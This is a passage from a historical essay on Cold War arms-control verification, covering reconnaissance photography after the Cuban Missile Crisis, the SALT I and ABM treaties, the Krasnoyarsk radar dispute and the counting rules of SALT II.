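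There were reasons to doubt that a sizeable hidden force remained. A missile is of little use without a transporter, an erector and a prepared site. Pilots had photographed 17 erectors awaiting shipment at Mariel, and any new launch site would have to be built in the open. The Air Force also flew intensive low-level searches for alternative sites and concealed stores, according to Russell's *Cuban Missile Crisis*. Kennedy judged that the missiles had gone, but at *The President's News Conference* (Kennedy, 1962) of 12 December he added that "these things are never 100 percent". He promised to keep checking that no missiles came back. Aircraft were better suited to this than to searching every cave, because much of the work of returning a missile to service would have to be done outdoors.

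### The bombers

Kennedy also wanted the Soviet Il-28 bombers removed. Khrushchev called this a new demand and argued that the aircraft were not offensive weapons because they could not survive without fighter cover. The two sides had agreed to remove "offensive" weapons without agreeing on a list, and photographs could not resolve their disagreement over which weapons counted.

On 20 November Khrushchev gave way, and Kennedy lifted the blockade. Kennedy later thought that the low-level flights had helped, because Castro could not tolerate aircraft at 200 feet every day and could not shoot one down without inviting a much heavier reprisal. The flights can be only part of the explanation, because the Navy's report shows that Washington cancelled them day by day in the week before the agreement. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume XI*, Khrushchev retreated after American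 officials prepared to threaten a harsher blockade.

The United States verified the removal of the bombers the same way it had verified the removal of the missiles. U-2s photographed mechanics taking the bombers apart at San Julián airfield. On 5 December Moscow supplied a list of three ships and 42 bombers (coincidentally the same as the number of missiles). At sea, the crews opened the ends of the crates to show the fuselages inside, and by 7 December the Navy had photographed all 42, according to the Navy Department Library.

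The bombers also give some idea of how many aircraft the photographs had missed. Photographs from 1 November showed 27 Il-28s, 21 of them still in crates, and on 20 November Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, spoke of 30. But 42 left Cuba. Interpreters had undercounted them even though they knew what an Il-28 crate looked like and pilots had photographed the *Kasimov*, one of the ships that later took the bombers away, delivering some of them in September.

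### Settling for overflights

Kennedy had made his promise not to invade Cuba conditional on UN verification, and because inspectors never got in, he gave only a qualified assurance. Eisenhower and the negotiator John McCloy both advised him to settle quickly and rely on overflights and other intelligence, since neither expected much from UN inspectors. On 21 November Kennedy dropped his demand for inspection on the ground. The negotiators in New York continued into December but failed to agree, partly because the American draft referred to continued overflights. They ended with a joint letter telling the Secretary-General that they could not resolve their differences.

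Rumours that missiles remained in Cuba continued into the new year. On 6 February 1963 John Hughes, an assistant to the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), went through the aerial photographs on national television alongside the secretary of defense, Robert McNamara (DIA, 2015). A transcript at History in Pieces shows that the briefing traced the missiles and then the bombers chronologically, and included pictures of the former missile bases only a few days old. McCone's *Statement by the Director of Central Intelligence, February 6* gave the agreed view of the American intelligence agencies on the same day.

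In 1956 the CIA had lowered its estimate of Soviet bombers without being able to tell Congress why. In the Cuban case, the government showed its evidence on television. The photographs could show that the launch sites were empty, but they could not disprove claims that missiles were hidden in caves.

### "Our best inspector"

In a *Television and Radio Interview* (Kennedy, 1962), recorded on 16 December and broadcast the next day, Kennedy told George Herman of CBS that Khrushchev's offer of inspection had not raised hopes of a wider breakthrough. Herman then asked whether past inspections, for example in North Korea, where neutral teams were assigned to check the 1953 armistice, gave him any hope that inspection would work as a system. "No," Kennedy replied, "the camera I think is actually going to be our best inspector."

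His reason was that adequate inspection would mean opening up Cuba and the Soviet Union, and a totalitarian system "must exist only in secrecy". Such a system might admit some inspectors, he said, but it would never admit enough of them, or give them enough freedom, to make inspection worthwhile.

The events of the previous weeks only partly fit Kennedy's theory of totalitarianism. Khrushchev had agreed to let the United Nations into the Soviet missile sites in Cuba, though this conceded little, since the sites lay outside the Soviet Union and would soon be empty. Castro refused, citing sovereignty, and he had a real grievance, because two larger powers had settled his country's defences without him. Open societies have also refused inspectors, as the British Admiralty did between the wars. But Kennedy's practical conclusion does not depend on his theory, because an aircraft or a satellite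 does not need the host's permission, whatever the host's reasons for refusing.

### Other substitutes for inspectors, 1961–65

There were other efforts at the time to do without inspectors, and the most successful led to a ban on nuclear tests. According to a declassified history from the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), the phrase "existing means of detection" entered the talks in 1961, when negotiators discussed a ban on tests in the atmosphere. Each side would rely on instruments it already had, such as those that picked up radioactive debris, instead of inspectors. The 1963 treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, took this approach and has no article on verification. That October the United States launched the first pair of Vela satellites to detect nuclear explosions in space. The treaty could do without inspectors because it left out underground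 tests, which had caused the dispute over three or seven inspections.

Negotiators also discussed instruments to detect underground nuclear tests. In a letter to Kennedy on 19 December 1962, Khrushchev offered to allow three sealed, automatic earthquake recorders on Soviet territory, along with two or three inspections a year. The recorders would have reduced the number of suspicious tremors that inspectors needed to investigate on site. Washington considered both numbers too low, and negotiators dropped the idea along with the proposed ban on underground tests.

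Amrom Katz, an aerial reconnaissance specialist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that did much of its work for the Air Force, asked how well cameras would do against someone trying to deceive them. Katz (1961) sent a set of notes, including "The Open Mouth Policy versus the Open Skies Policy", to the general who directed the Air Force's missile and satellite office. Another paper, "Hiders and Finders", treated inspection as a contest between people who conceal weapons and people who look for them. Both papers are appendices to a set of declassified notes in the NRO's files, which recommended dropping the word "intrusion" from discussions of inspection and described Soviet satellite reconnaissance as "our good luck". In *The Soviets and the U-2 Photos*, Katz (1963) studied how Moscow reacted to American reconnaissance. He had no plan for a treaty checked only by camera, and he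 is usually credited with a later remark that nobody had ever found anything the Russians had successfully hidden.

Several plans for Cuba itself still depended on human observers. The Soviets suggested that the Red Cross inspect cargoes bound for the island, and Washington agreed, but the plan almost failed over the cost of chartering ships for the inspectors. Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, proposed that Latin American diplomats in Cuba confirm the withdrawal. In a letter of 14 November, printed in the State Department's *Cuban Missile Crisis and Aftermath*, Khrushchev revived the Soviet plan of 1955 for observation posts and added UN posts around the Caribbean. Neither plan survived the December negotiations.

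The United Nations did not fly its own aircraft over Cuba. In *Telegram 1585 from USUN, November 1*, Stevenson reported that U Thant had no suggestions about verification. U Thant evidently assumed that American flights would continue, because he asked only that there be none before Friday, when the dismantling was expected to be complete. The United States, one of the two parties to the dispute, thus did the work that UN inspectors would have done.

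Kennedy's remark did not become American policy for some years. According to the NRO history, the United States insisted on some form of on-site inspection in every discussion of arms limits with the Soviet Union from 1946 to 1970. The Soviet Union usually replied that inspection would have to wait for general and complete disarmament.

### The gap before 14 October

The United States nearly found the missiles too late because it made too few flights over the right part of the island. *The "Photo Gap" that Delayed Discovery of Missiles* (Holland, 2005) describes how this happened. On 29 August a U-2 photographed launch sites in Cuba for the SA-2, the anti-aircraft missile that had brought down Powers in 1960. On 9 September a U-2 flown by a pilot from Taiwan was lost over China. The next day Bundy and the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, who feared an international uproar if another aircraft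 was lost, pressed the CIA to keep its flights away from the SA-2 sites.

Four short U-2 flights replaced the single long one. Two would stay over international waters, and two would cross small parts of central and eastern Cuba. The flights took much longer to complete than planned because it was the stormy season and the CIA cancelled a mission whenever forecasters expected clouds to cover more than a quarter of the sky. The last two flights, on 5 and 7 October, found no ballistic missiles.

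Recognisable missile equipment reached San Cristóbal on 17 and 18 September. A Cuban agent had already reported secret work in the area, and refugees had seen large missiles on the road west from Havana. CIA officers used these reports to mark out an area on a map, and on 9 October a White House committee recommended a single flight over western Cuba. An Air Force colonel put the chance of losing the aircraft at one in six. Bad weather and pilot training delayed the flight until 14 October, when the pilot took 928 photographs in six minutes over ground that no U-2 had photographed for 45 days. Interpreters recognised the missiles in the photographs the following afternoon.

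Historians disagree about how much the gap mattered. Raymond Garthoff, a leading scholar of the crisis, held that finding the missiles a week or two earlier would not have changed Kennedy's position. Holland thinks it is more useful to consider what would have happened if they had been found later. If the flight had been delayed another week or ten days, Kennedy would have learned at the same moment that the missiles were there and that they were ready to fire, and he might not have had time for a blockade. The margin may have been smaller than Holland suggests. According to the State Department's summary, the CIA reported on 18 October, three days after interpreters found the missiles, that some were already operational.

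The camera's ground resolution was sufficient, and it worked as intended on 14 October. The difficulty was that for over a month, officials had kept it away from the area with the missiles to avoid an incident.

### Warheads and troops

Better coverage would not have shown whether Soviet missiles in Cuba had nuclear warheads. American aircraft photographed the bunkers that Soviet crews were building for the warheads, but the pictures could neither establish nor rule out that warheads were inside, Anderson writes in *On the Trail of the Alexandrovsk*, a CIA article once classified secret. A telegram in the State Department records shows that when Stevenson listed verifying the warheads' removal as an open question in early November, Kuznetsov denied that it was open.

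Photographs that reached Washington in January 1963 showed the *Aleksandrovsk*, a merchant ship, at a naval missile base on the Kola Inlet in the Soviet Arctic the previous October. Analysts had never seen a merchant ship at the base, where the Soviet navy probably stored nuclear warheads. American aircraft had photographed about three-quarters of the ships heading for Cuba, but not this one. Analysts then searched the photographs of returning ships and found it at sea on 10 November, with six vans for missile nose cones on deck. It had called at Mariel on 3 November and was back at the Arctic base by 23 November. Anderson concluded only that the ship "may have carried" warheads. Moscow had accused American destroyers of stopping the same ship on 9 November, when the Navy was looking for missiles.

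After the crisis, interpreters went back to their old film. In two photographs from 23 October, they found warhead vans at San Cristóbal and a warhead base beside the runway at Mariel. They had not recognized either at the time because they did not yet know what warhead vans or a warhead base looked like.

Soldiers were even harder to count, because they could cross the ocean below deck. On the *Alapayevsk*, the Navy saw cots and blankets through the open hatches. When Kennedy lifted the blockade on 20 November, he said that analysts had identified a number of Soviet ground combat units only in recent days. Soviet officers have since put the force at about 42,000 men, roughly four times the American estimate in October.

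Some Soviet units in Cuba had short-range rockets, called Luna in Russian and Frog by NATO, that could carry either conventional or nuclear warheads. Photo interpreters spotted the launchers on 25 October but could not tell from the photographs which kind of warhead they had. American officials learned only in 1992 that nuclear warheads for the Lunas had been in Cuba during the crisis. The American invasion plan had the 101st Airborne Division parachuting onto the runway at Mariel, next to the warhead base.

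## SALT I and the ABM Treaty, 1972: treaties checked by satellite

On 26 May 1972, President Richard Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow that their governments would verify without inspectors. Both came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which opened in Helsinki in November 1969, and historians usually call the pair SALT I.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against incoming missiles. A country with a strong defence might hope to strike first and shoot down whatever its enemy fired back, and the enemy would probably build more missiles to get through. The treaty allowed each side two defended areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with at most 100 interceptor missiles in each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one area each. The five-year Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for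 long-range offensive missiles while the two sides tried to negotiate a more complete agreement.

### Why the limits fell on launchers

A launcher is whatever a crew fires a missile from: a silo, a vehicle or a tube in a submarine. Satellites can photograph few missiles, because workers assemble them in factories and move them under covers. A limit on silos and submarine tubes is easier to check. A silo stays in one place, and a submarine takes years to build and returns to one of a few bases, where a satellite can photograph the row of hatches over its missile tubes.

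In testimony printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), Sidney Graybeal, a former CIA missile specialist who worked on the American side of the talks, said that American planners turned from limiting missiles to limiting launchers in about 1966 because the country's surveillance systems could monitor launchers more readily. The Soviet government had refused a 1964 American proposal to freeze missile numbers, citing the extensive on-site inspection it would have needed. Graybeal suspected that the Soviet government also disliked negotiating while it was behind.

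By the late 1960s American intelligence was confident of its count of Soviet intercontinental missile complexes. A 1968 report stated flatly that the Soviet Union had established no new ones in the past year. According to a CIA history quoted in The Space Review, analysts could write this because they believed that Corona satellites would have photographed any new complex.

An officer at the NRO, which ran the satellites, wrote that the agency had to "temper the optimism" of the negotiators. The NRO calculated that in the worst case each of its two main photographic satellites would have to fly six missions a year instead of four, at an extra cost of $144 million, partly to search built-up areas twice every six months for interceptor launchers on vehicles. One of the two satellites, Hexagon, was designed to combine the wide coverage of Corona with the sharpness of Gambit. The Nixon administration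 had cancelled it in 1969 to save money, but reinstated it after the CIA showed that the American proposals for SALT depended on its pictures.

### The ceilings

The agreement and its protocol set different limits for the two countries, as the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* sets out:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers for intercontinental missiles on land | 1,054 | 1,618 |
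| Submarine missile tubes at the start | 656 | 740 |
| Most submarine tubes allowed, after trading in older launchers | 710 | 950 |
| Most modern missile submarines allowed | 44 | 62 |

Either side could go above its starting number of submarine tubes only by dismantling an equal number of older launchers. The overall totals therefore stayed at about 1,710 for the United States and 2,360 for the Soviet Union.

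The Interim Agreement bans each side from starting to build new land-based missile launchers after 1 July 1972, but gives no figure for them. The Soviet total is an American estimate that includes silos still under construction, according to the commentary in the Aerospace Corporation's copy of the *Interim Agreement* (2021). A ban on new construction was easier to check than a numerical limit, because an analyst can compare two pictures of the same ground and look for fresh digging without knowing the starting number. In Cuba, the United States could not prove that every missile had left because it had never counted the arrivals.

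Washington accepted the lower totals because it was ahead in warheads. According to the *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), American notes from the month of the signing, the United States had no plans to build more launchers on land. It was instead fitting its Minuteman missiles with several warheads each, which would raise the force from about 1,100 warheads to about 2,100.

The Interim Agreement does not cover mobile land-based intercontinental missiles. The United States wanted to ban them because limits on them would be hard to verify. The Soviet delegation replied that neither side had any, so a freeze should not apply to them. On 20 May the American delegation withdrew its demand and declared, in a statement that did not bind the Soviet Union, that it would regard any deployment of such missiles as inconsistent with the agreement's objectives.

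### What each side promised

The two agreements contain almost the same article on verification. It requires each government to use the "national technical means of verification at its disposal" in a manner consistent with generally recognised principles of international law. These means are a state's own surveillance systems, most importantly photographic satellites, but also satellites and ground stations that picked up radio signals from missile tests. The reference to international law ruled out flights like those of the U-2 but not satellites, which the Soviet Union had quietly stopped objecting to in 1963.

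The next clause forbade either side to interfere with the other's national technical means when they operated lawfully. It protected satellites from attack but did not ban building anti-satellite weapons, which the Soviet Union had tested in October 1970. The clause also left room for argument about which pictures it protected. A 1979 Soviet article on space law called observation from space unlawful if it went beyond what was needed to verify a treaty and gathered other intelligence. The two kinds of observation cannot be separated, because the same photograph can serve both purposes.

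The remaining clause barred both sides from using "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification by national technical means". This was an unusual promise between armed rivals, and its wording was narrow. Each side could still hide anything that the agreements did not limit. Neither had to change its "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices", so a shipyard that worked under a roof in 1972 could keep the roof. This worried the American delegation, which stated on 20 May that it considered the clause particularly important at sites for fitting out and berthing submarines.

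The governments set up a joint body for disputes, the Standing Consultative Commission, which began meeting in Geneva in 1973. Either side could raise an activity it found ambiguous, and the other could volunteer information to explain it. The commission also wrote detailed rules for dismantling old launchers. It had no power to decide who was right, and it met in private, so the public had to take the results on trust. Graybeal, the American commissioner from 1973 to 1976, thought privacy useful because a government could ask about something odd without outsiders concluding at once that the other side had cheated.

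### A phrase without a definition

Neither agreement defines "national technical means". In SIPRI's *Technology and politics*, Krass found this surprising, since the negotiators had defined much smaller matters in great detail. He reports an American official's explanation that Washington did not want to discuss its more sensitive systems with the Soviets, and that any system missing from a list might lose its protection. American negotiators also said that some of the best American listening stations were in third countries, and that the Soviet Union would not accept a definition that recognised them, while Washington would not accept one that left them out.

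As a partial substitute for a definition, the American delegation planned to read a statement into the record that the article required no change in current operating practices, and the Soviet delegation agreed to stay silent. But in February 1972 the Soviets said they would reply that the article was adequate as it stood. The American agencies then disagreed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted an agreed statement that current practices were legal, and the office of the secretary of defense wanted at least a formal American one. The CIA, the State Department and the arms control agency preferred to say nothing. Major Harold Coyle, who followed the talks for the NRO, recorded the fear that without a statement the Soviets might one day challenge the satellites or the ground stations.

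None of the agreed statements published with the treaty covers this point. The Soviet Union did not challenge photographic satellites, but it never accepted the ground stations as legitimate, so Coyle's fear proved half right. The vagueness also had an advantage, because both sides could introduce new kinds of sensor without reopening the treaty.

### Admitting that the satellites existed

By 1972 newspapers had been writing about spy satellites for years, and each superpower knew that the other had them. American officials still refused to confirm their existence, under a secrecy rule the Kennedy administration had imposed in 1961. Krass thinks this secrecy probably helped at first, because it spared Soviet leaders public embarrassment and made it easier for those who favoured satellites to prevail in Moscow.

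Once treaties depended on secret satellites, senators and voters wanted to know how the government would catch a Soviet violation, and it could not tell them. In May 1969 the head of NASA, Thomas Paine, had written a top-secret paper proposing an openly acknowledged satellite built only for verifying arms agreements. It could supply public evidence while the other satellites stayed secret. The administration rejected the idea. When NATO allies began asking in 1970 about a clause to protect satellites, the NRO wanted the State Department's representatives reminded that Washington did not openly discuss satellite reconnaissance.

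Officials called the question of whether to admit that the United States used reconnaissance satellites the "fact of" problem. The Nixon administration considered admitting it in 1972. President Jimmy Carter did so on 1 October 1978, in a speech at the Kennedy Space Center, as Richelson recounts in *Declassifying the "Fact of" Satellite Reconnaissance* (2007), a National Security Archive document collection. Carter's officials needed to convince doubters that the United States could monitor the next agreement, SALT II. A memorandum to the CIA director shows that they had considered admitting only that photographic satellites were among the means of verification. Three days before the speech, the NRO's *Declassification of "Fact Of" Photographic Satellite Reconnaissance* (1978) warned staff that no other security rule had changed and that the NRO itself was "still not officially admissible".

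The government released no satellite pictures to support the speech. Krass argued that it should have, since photographs might have helped Carter win ratification of SALT II, and he blamed habits of secrecy in the intelligence agencies. Graybeal disagreed. He thought Soviet uncertainty about how much the United States could see was one of the best deterrents to cheating, and that the Soviets already knew too much. Both arguments have force. Senators needed evidence to decide how to vote, but releasing it could have made Soviet planners less wary of cheating.

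### What a closed silo hides

A satellite image of a closed silo shows one launcher, whether its missile carries one warhead or ten. The 1972 limits did not restrict MIRVs, missiles with several warheads that can each strike a different target, so the number of warheads could grow quickly while the number of launchers stayed the same.

American officials had considered a ban on MIRV tests, which would catch the weapons at an earlier stage. In a test, a missile releases several objects in space, and radars can track them. But American reconnaissance satellites also released objects in space when they returned their film to Earth. Corona and Gambit each carried two film capsules by 1969, and Hexagon would carry four. Colonel Lew Allen of the NRO examined the differences an observer might use to tell film capsules from warheads. Capsules usually slow down high in the atmosphere, while warheads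 keep most of their speed, but engineers could test a warhead with almost any drag or weight. The time and place of release and the rockets on each object were not conclusive either. Allen concluded that nobody could define a ban precisely enough to verify it without also covering the satellites.

His colleague Captain John Meceda objected instead that a test ban would stop the United States, where Congress would never pay for secret tests, but not the Soviet Union. Even a perfect definition might not have produced a ban, because the United States was about to deploy MIRVs and was relying on them to offset the larger number of Soviet launchers. Washington therefore had its own reason to leave out a ban, though the satellites' inability to see warheads made the omission easier to justify.

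The SALT I limits became less attractive when Soviet missiles grew. The United States had tried to stop the Soviet Union from replacing light missiles with heavy ones, but the Soviet delegation would not agree on a definition of "heavy". Both sides agreed instead not to increase silo dimensions by more than 10 to 15 per cent. The volume of a cylinder depends on its depth and the square of its width, so making a silo 15 per cent deeper adds 15 per cent to its volume, making it 15 per cent wider adds 32 per cent, and doing both adds 52 per cent. Paul Nitze, one of the American negotiators, said that they had meant the increase to apply to only one dimension, but the agreed wording did not say so.

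The Soviet Union then began to replace its SS-11 missile, which had a volume of 69 cubic metres, with the SS-19, which had about 100. These figures come from the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), which strongly criticised Soviet conduct but acknowledged that American intelligence had not found silos enlarged beyond the limit. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States to Monitor SALT II* (1979) called the Soviet ability to make this replacement unanticipated and concluded that it had got round the safeguard. The State Department judged that the SS-19 did not violate the agreement. The United States had declared its own definition of a heavy missile on the day of the signing, but as Graybeal told the senators, unilateral statements could not be relied on to influence the Soviets.

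### Shelters, nets and extra silos

One of the first arguments under the concealment clause was about the shelters that American construction crews had long put over Minuteman silos to keep off rain and snow. Until 1972 these covered 28 or 65 square metres. From 1973, while modernising the silos, crews used prefabricated shelters of about 250 square metres. Between four and twelve silos had one at any time, each for ten days to four weeks.

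The Soviet Union complained that the shelters were deliberate concealment. Washington answered that they were only for the weather, and in early 1977 it reduced their size by almost half. *Trying to Soothe SALT's Critics*, a 1978 press report, described the Soviets as then dropping the matter, but the State Department's 1979 account records that they went on objecting. In November 1978 they complained more specifically that the shelters made it harder to distinguish Minuteman silos holding single-warhead missiles from those holding missiles with several warheads. The United States stopped using the shelters in May 1979. Graybeal considered the shelter complaint the only legitimate one that the Soviets brought to the commission.

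American complaints followed a similar course. In 1974 Soviet concealment around missile programmes increased substantially. The United States protested in the commission, and by early 1975 the concealment had stopped increasing. Two years later a large net appeared over a silo at a Soviet test range. The United States argued that the net could hide an illegal increase in the silo's size. The Soviets replied that the agreement did not apply to the work, but they removed the net.

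Another dispute began in 1973, when American satellites photographed additional silos under construction at Soviet missile fields, about 150 of them according to the Heritage Foundation. If they were for missiles, they broke the agreement. Analysts could count them in the images but could not at first tell them apart from launchers, because they were cylindrical, had doors that could blow open and suspended their contents on shock absorbers, as missile silos do. The Soviets said that they were protected bunkers for the officers who controlled launches. The United States accepted this only in early 1977, after gathering more intelligence and holding several rounds of discussion.

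In early 1976 the Soviet Union was late in dismantling 41 old launchers that it had to destroy in exchange for new submarine tubes. American officials had noticed the delay and were preparing to complain, but the Soviets admitted it first.

These explanations did not satisfy Senator Henry Jackson, the most influential critic of SALT. According to a record in the Ford Library, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger complained at a meeting in March 1975 that Jackson was using loopholes in the first agreement to build a case against the next one. The Heritage Foundation, which made the critics' case in detail, accepted that the Soviet Union was unlikely to risk installing 150 illegal missiles, since a programme of that size would be detected. It worried instead that small breaches and exploited ambiguities would add up, and that American officials would explain each of them away because they wanted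 another treaty.

Krass, writing in 1985, thought such critics exaggerated what a state could hide. In one scenario, the Soviet Union would hide 500 intercontinental missiles in ordinary-looking industrial buildings. Every stage, from moving the missiles to assembling the crews, risked discovery, and the plan ended with the Soviet Union risking nuclear war. Krass proposed a working rule that the more a violation mattered militarily, the harder it would be to keep secret. This rule addresses fears of a hidden arsenal better than it addresses the Heritage Foundation's criticism, because the foundation's example, the SS-19, was militarily important but not hidden.

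### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

The ABM Treaty had to deal with radars as well as interceptors. Both countries used large radars to warn of an attack, and a missile defence also needs them to track incoming warheads and direct interceptors. These radars take years to build, so a country that already had them throughout its interior could break out of the treaty fairly quickly by adding interceptors.

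Article VI of the ABM Treaty set a rule that a satellite could check. It allows each party to build new early-warning radars only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward" (text published by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library). A radar there can detect incoming missiles, but it contributes little to the defence of places inland, as the Federation of American Scientists explains in its copy of the treaty.

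A separate statement barred other electronically steered radars outside the treaty's permitted categories if their average power in watts multiplied by their antenna area in square metres exceeded three million. An antenna of 30 m by 40 m, the size of the transmitter on the newest Soviet early-warning radars, reaches that limit at 2,500 watts, roughly the power of an electric kettle, so almost any radar of this size would exceed it. The statement made an exception for radars that tracked objects in space. This was harder to check by photograph than a radar's location or direction, because it depended on what the owner meant to use the radar for.

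In July 1983 an American satellite photographed a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site*, American analysts concluded that work had been going on for several years and that planning must have begun at least five years earlier. Podvig, a Russian specialist on nuclear forces, gives a somewhat later date in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002): in September 1979 the Soviet government approved the plan that included this radar. If builders waited for approval, their work could have gone undetected for nearly four years, although the radar's two buildings were ten storeys high. American analysts did not expect the radar to operate until 1987, so the discovery left time to respond.

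The pictures showed that the station stood almost 3,000 miles (about 4,800 km) from the north-eastern border, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*, and that its antenna faced north-east, across Siberia towards that border. An early-warning radar in that position broke the rule both by standing inland and by facing inward. The Soviet government answered that the radar was instead for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed.

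The photographs alone were not enough to refute the Soviet claim that the Krasnoyarsk radar was for tracking satellites, but there were strong reasons to doubt it. According to a later account in Asia Times, the building closely resembled other new Soviet early-warning radars. The Christian Science Monitor article *Krasnoyarsk radar* pointed out that the radar was poorly oriented for tracking satellites but ideally oriented to close the last gap in Soviet early-warning coverage. The Soviet explanation was still partly true. Podvig shows that Soviet planners meant all their early-warning radars to help track objects in space, so a single radar could do both the permitted job and the forbidden one.

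American officials feared that the radar was meant for more than early warning. A 1985 government report suggested that the Soviet Union might be preparing a missile defence of its whole territory, and the radar could have directed interceptors for it. Its wavelength would have been a clue to its purpose. Podvig gives 1.5 to 2 m for Soviet early-warning radars of this type and about 10 cm for the first radars of Moscow's missile defence. By the formula for ground resolution given earlier, an antenna 80 m wide can separate objects 1,000 km away only if they are at least about 23 km apart at a wavelength of 1.5 m, or about 1.5 km apart at 10 cm. Real radars can locate a single object more precisely than this, but longer waves are still much worse for guiding an interceptor. A listening station could have measured the wavelength within minutes of the radar being switched on, but the radar was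 unfinished and not yet transmitting.

### From the congressional visit to the Soviet admission

Soviet officials knew that the American complaint was sound. In an internal note of 24 December 1986, published by George Washington University, the arms specialist Vitaly Katayev wrote that the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI, because its antenna faced the country's interior. He also noted that the Americans disputed the Soviet explanation that the radar was for tracking objects in space.

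In April 1987 *Jane's Defence Weekly* printed a satellite photograph of the station issued by a commercial Swedish company, Space Media Network, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987). The photograph appeared to support the American account of where the radar was. That September the Soviet government let members of the US Congress tour the site, which was almost unheard of for a secret military installation. The radar's purpose remained unclear after the tour, according to a Los Angeles Times editorial, *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk*, which noted that two sites permitted by the treaty could have done the same job. Visitors could judge the quality of the building work, which seemed poor, but they could learn little about equipment that had not yet been installed.

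In July 1988 Moscow offered to dismantle the radar if the United States would observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, also proposed turning it into a centre for international work in space, and the government handed it to the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Washington rejected these offers and insisted on complete destruction.

In September 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted to the American secretary of state, James Baker, that the station was an early-warning radar, built inland to save money and trouble, and said his government would take it down. A month later he told the Soviet parliament that a station "equal in size to the Egyptian Pyramids" had openly violated the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. He also said that the United States was breaching the same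 treaty by modernising radars in Greenland and England, and that Moscow now had the moral right to demand an answer (Los Angeles Times, 1989).

Two Soviet arms control experts, Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov, later explained why the Soviet Union built the Krasnoyarsk radar where the treaty did not allow it. Krepon, an American arms control analyst, summarises their account in *Krasnoyarsk* (2019). A lawful site in the far north, such as Norilsk, had brutal weather and lacked the infrastructure for such a large project. The defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, and the General Staff chose a cheaper site inland, used space tracking as the cover story, and did not foresee how much trouble the decision would cause. On this account, they violated the treaty for convenience, not to start a national missile defence. American critics were therefore right about the breach but wrong about the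 motive that alarmed them most, which photographs could not have shown.

The demolition left the gap in Soviet early-warning coverage open. Podvig doubts that the gap mattered much, because the only American missiles that could exploit it were on submarines in the Pacific and were not suited to destroying Soviet missile silos in a first strike.

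## SALT II to New START: weapons put on view for satellites

The agreements of 1972 limited what satellites could already count. Later treaties also changed some of the weapons, and how crews handled them, so that satellites could tell one kind from another. This began with SALT II, which President Carter and Brezhnev signed in Vienna on 18 June 1979. Morić and Korda write that both rounds of SALT provided for short-notice inspections, but the text of SALT II contains no such provision. Like SALT I, the treaty relied on national technical means and a ban on deliberate concealment, so each side had to be able to check every limit from outside the other's territory.

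### Counting by type

Each side could have 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers in total, falling to 2,250 in 1981, according to the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*. Within that total there were lower ceilings for the more dangerous weapons. Launchers for MIRVed missiles, together with bombers equipped for long-range cruise missiles, could not exceed 1,320. Launchers for MIRVed missiles alone could not exceed 1,200, of which no more than 820 could be on land. (A cruise missile is a small pilotless jet that flies to its target, and SALT II covered those able to fly more than 600 km.)

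The lower ceilings depended on the number of warheads in closed silos, which satellites still could not see. The negotiators dealt with this through a counting rule, which assigns an agreed value to each visible launcher or bomber, whatever it carries. Under the agreed statements in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), if a state had ever flight-tested a type of missile with two or more independently aimed warheads, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed, even if the state had also tested it with one warhead. Once a single launcher had contained or fired a MIRVed missile, all launchers of that type counted as launchers of MIRVed missiles.

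Observers therefore no longer had to see inside a silo to count MIRVed missiles. Radars and listening stations could detect a missile releasing its warheads during a test, satellite images could show the silos built for that missile, and analysts could count the silos. Putting single warheads on some MIRVed missiles did not help a state stay under the ceilings, because those missiles still counted as MIRVed.

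The rule worked only if silos for single-warhead missiles looked different from silos for MIRVed ones. At Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, in Ukraine, they looked alike, so the two governments agreed to count every launcher in both areas as MIRVed. They also agreed that any new or substantially rebuilt launcher for MIRVed missiles must differ visibly from launchers for other missiles, and they applied the same requirement to submarines.

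SALT II also restricted how many warheads a missile could carry. Neither side could test or deploy an existing type of land-based missile with more warheads than it had already tested on that type. The largest Soviet missile had been tested with ten. A missile could manoeuvre as if to release a warhead but keep it, so the negotiators agreed to count every such manoeuvre during a test, whether or not a warhead was released. The United States had tested its Minuteman III with seven warheads but deployed it with three, and it promised not to exceed three.

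Two other provisions repaired weaknesses in SALT I. One settled the argument over how much a silo could grow by limiting the increase in its volume to 32 per cent, so a builder could no longer enlarge both depth and diameter by 15 per cent. The other banned shelters over silos that blocked the view of the other side's satellites.

### Marks on bombers

A B-52 equipped for cruise missiles looks much like one that is not. Under SALT II, once a state had equipped one bomber for long-range cruise missiles, all bombers of the same type counted as carriers unless the others looked different. The treaty called such distinguishing features "functionally related observable differences", meaning ones visible to satellites that show whether an aircraft can do a particular job. The Soviet Union had to add them to 31 Bisons that it used as tankers, to show that they could no longer serve as bombers. The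 US Air Force had greatly overcounted Bisons in the 1950s.

The rule was easier to meet for the B-52 and the other bombers already in service. Any visible difference was enough to distinguish cruise missile carriers from the rest of the fleet, even if it had nothing to do with carrying missiles.

For the B-52G, an older model, the United States chose rounded fairings called strakelets, fitted where the front of the wing meets the fuselage. The fairings also housed larger air inlets to cool the aircraft's electronics. In 1981 the Air Force planned to convert 105 B-52Gs and leave 67 as ordinary bombers, and Soviet analysts could tell the two groups apart by the fairings.

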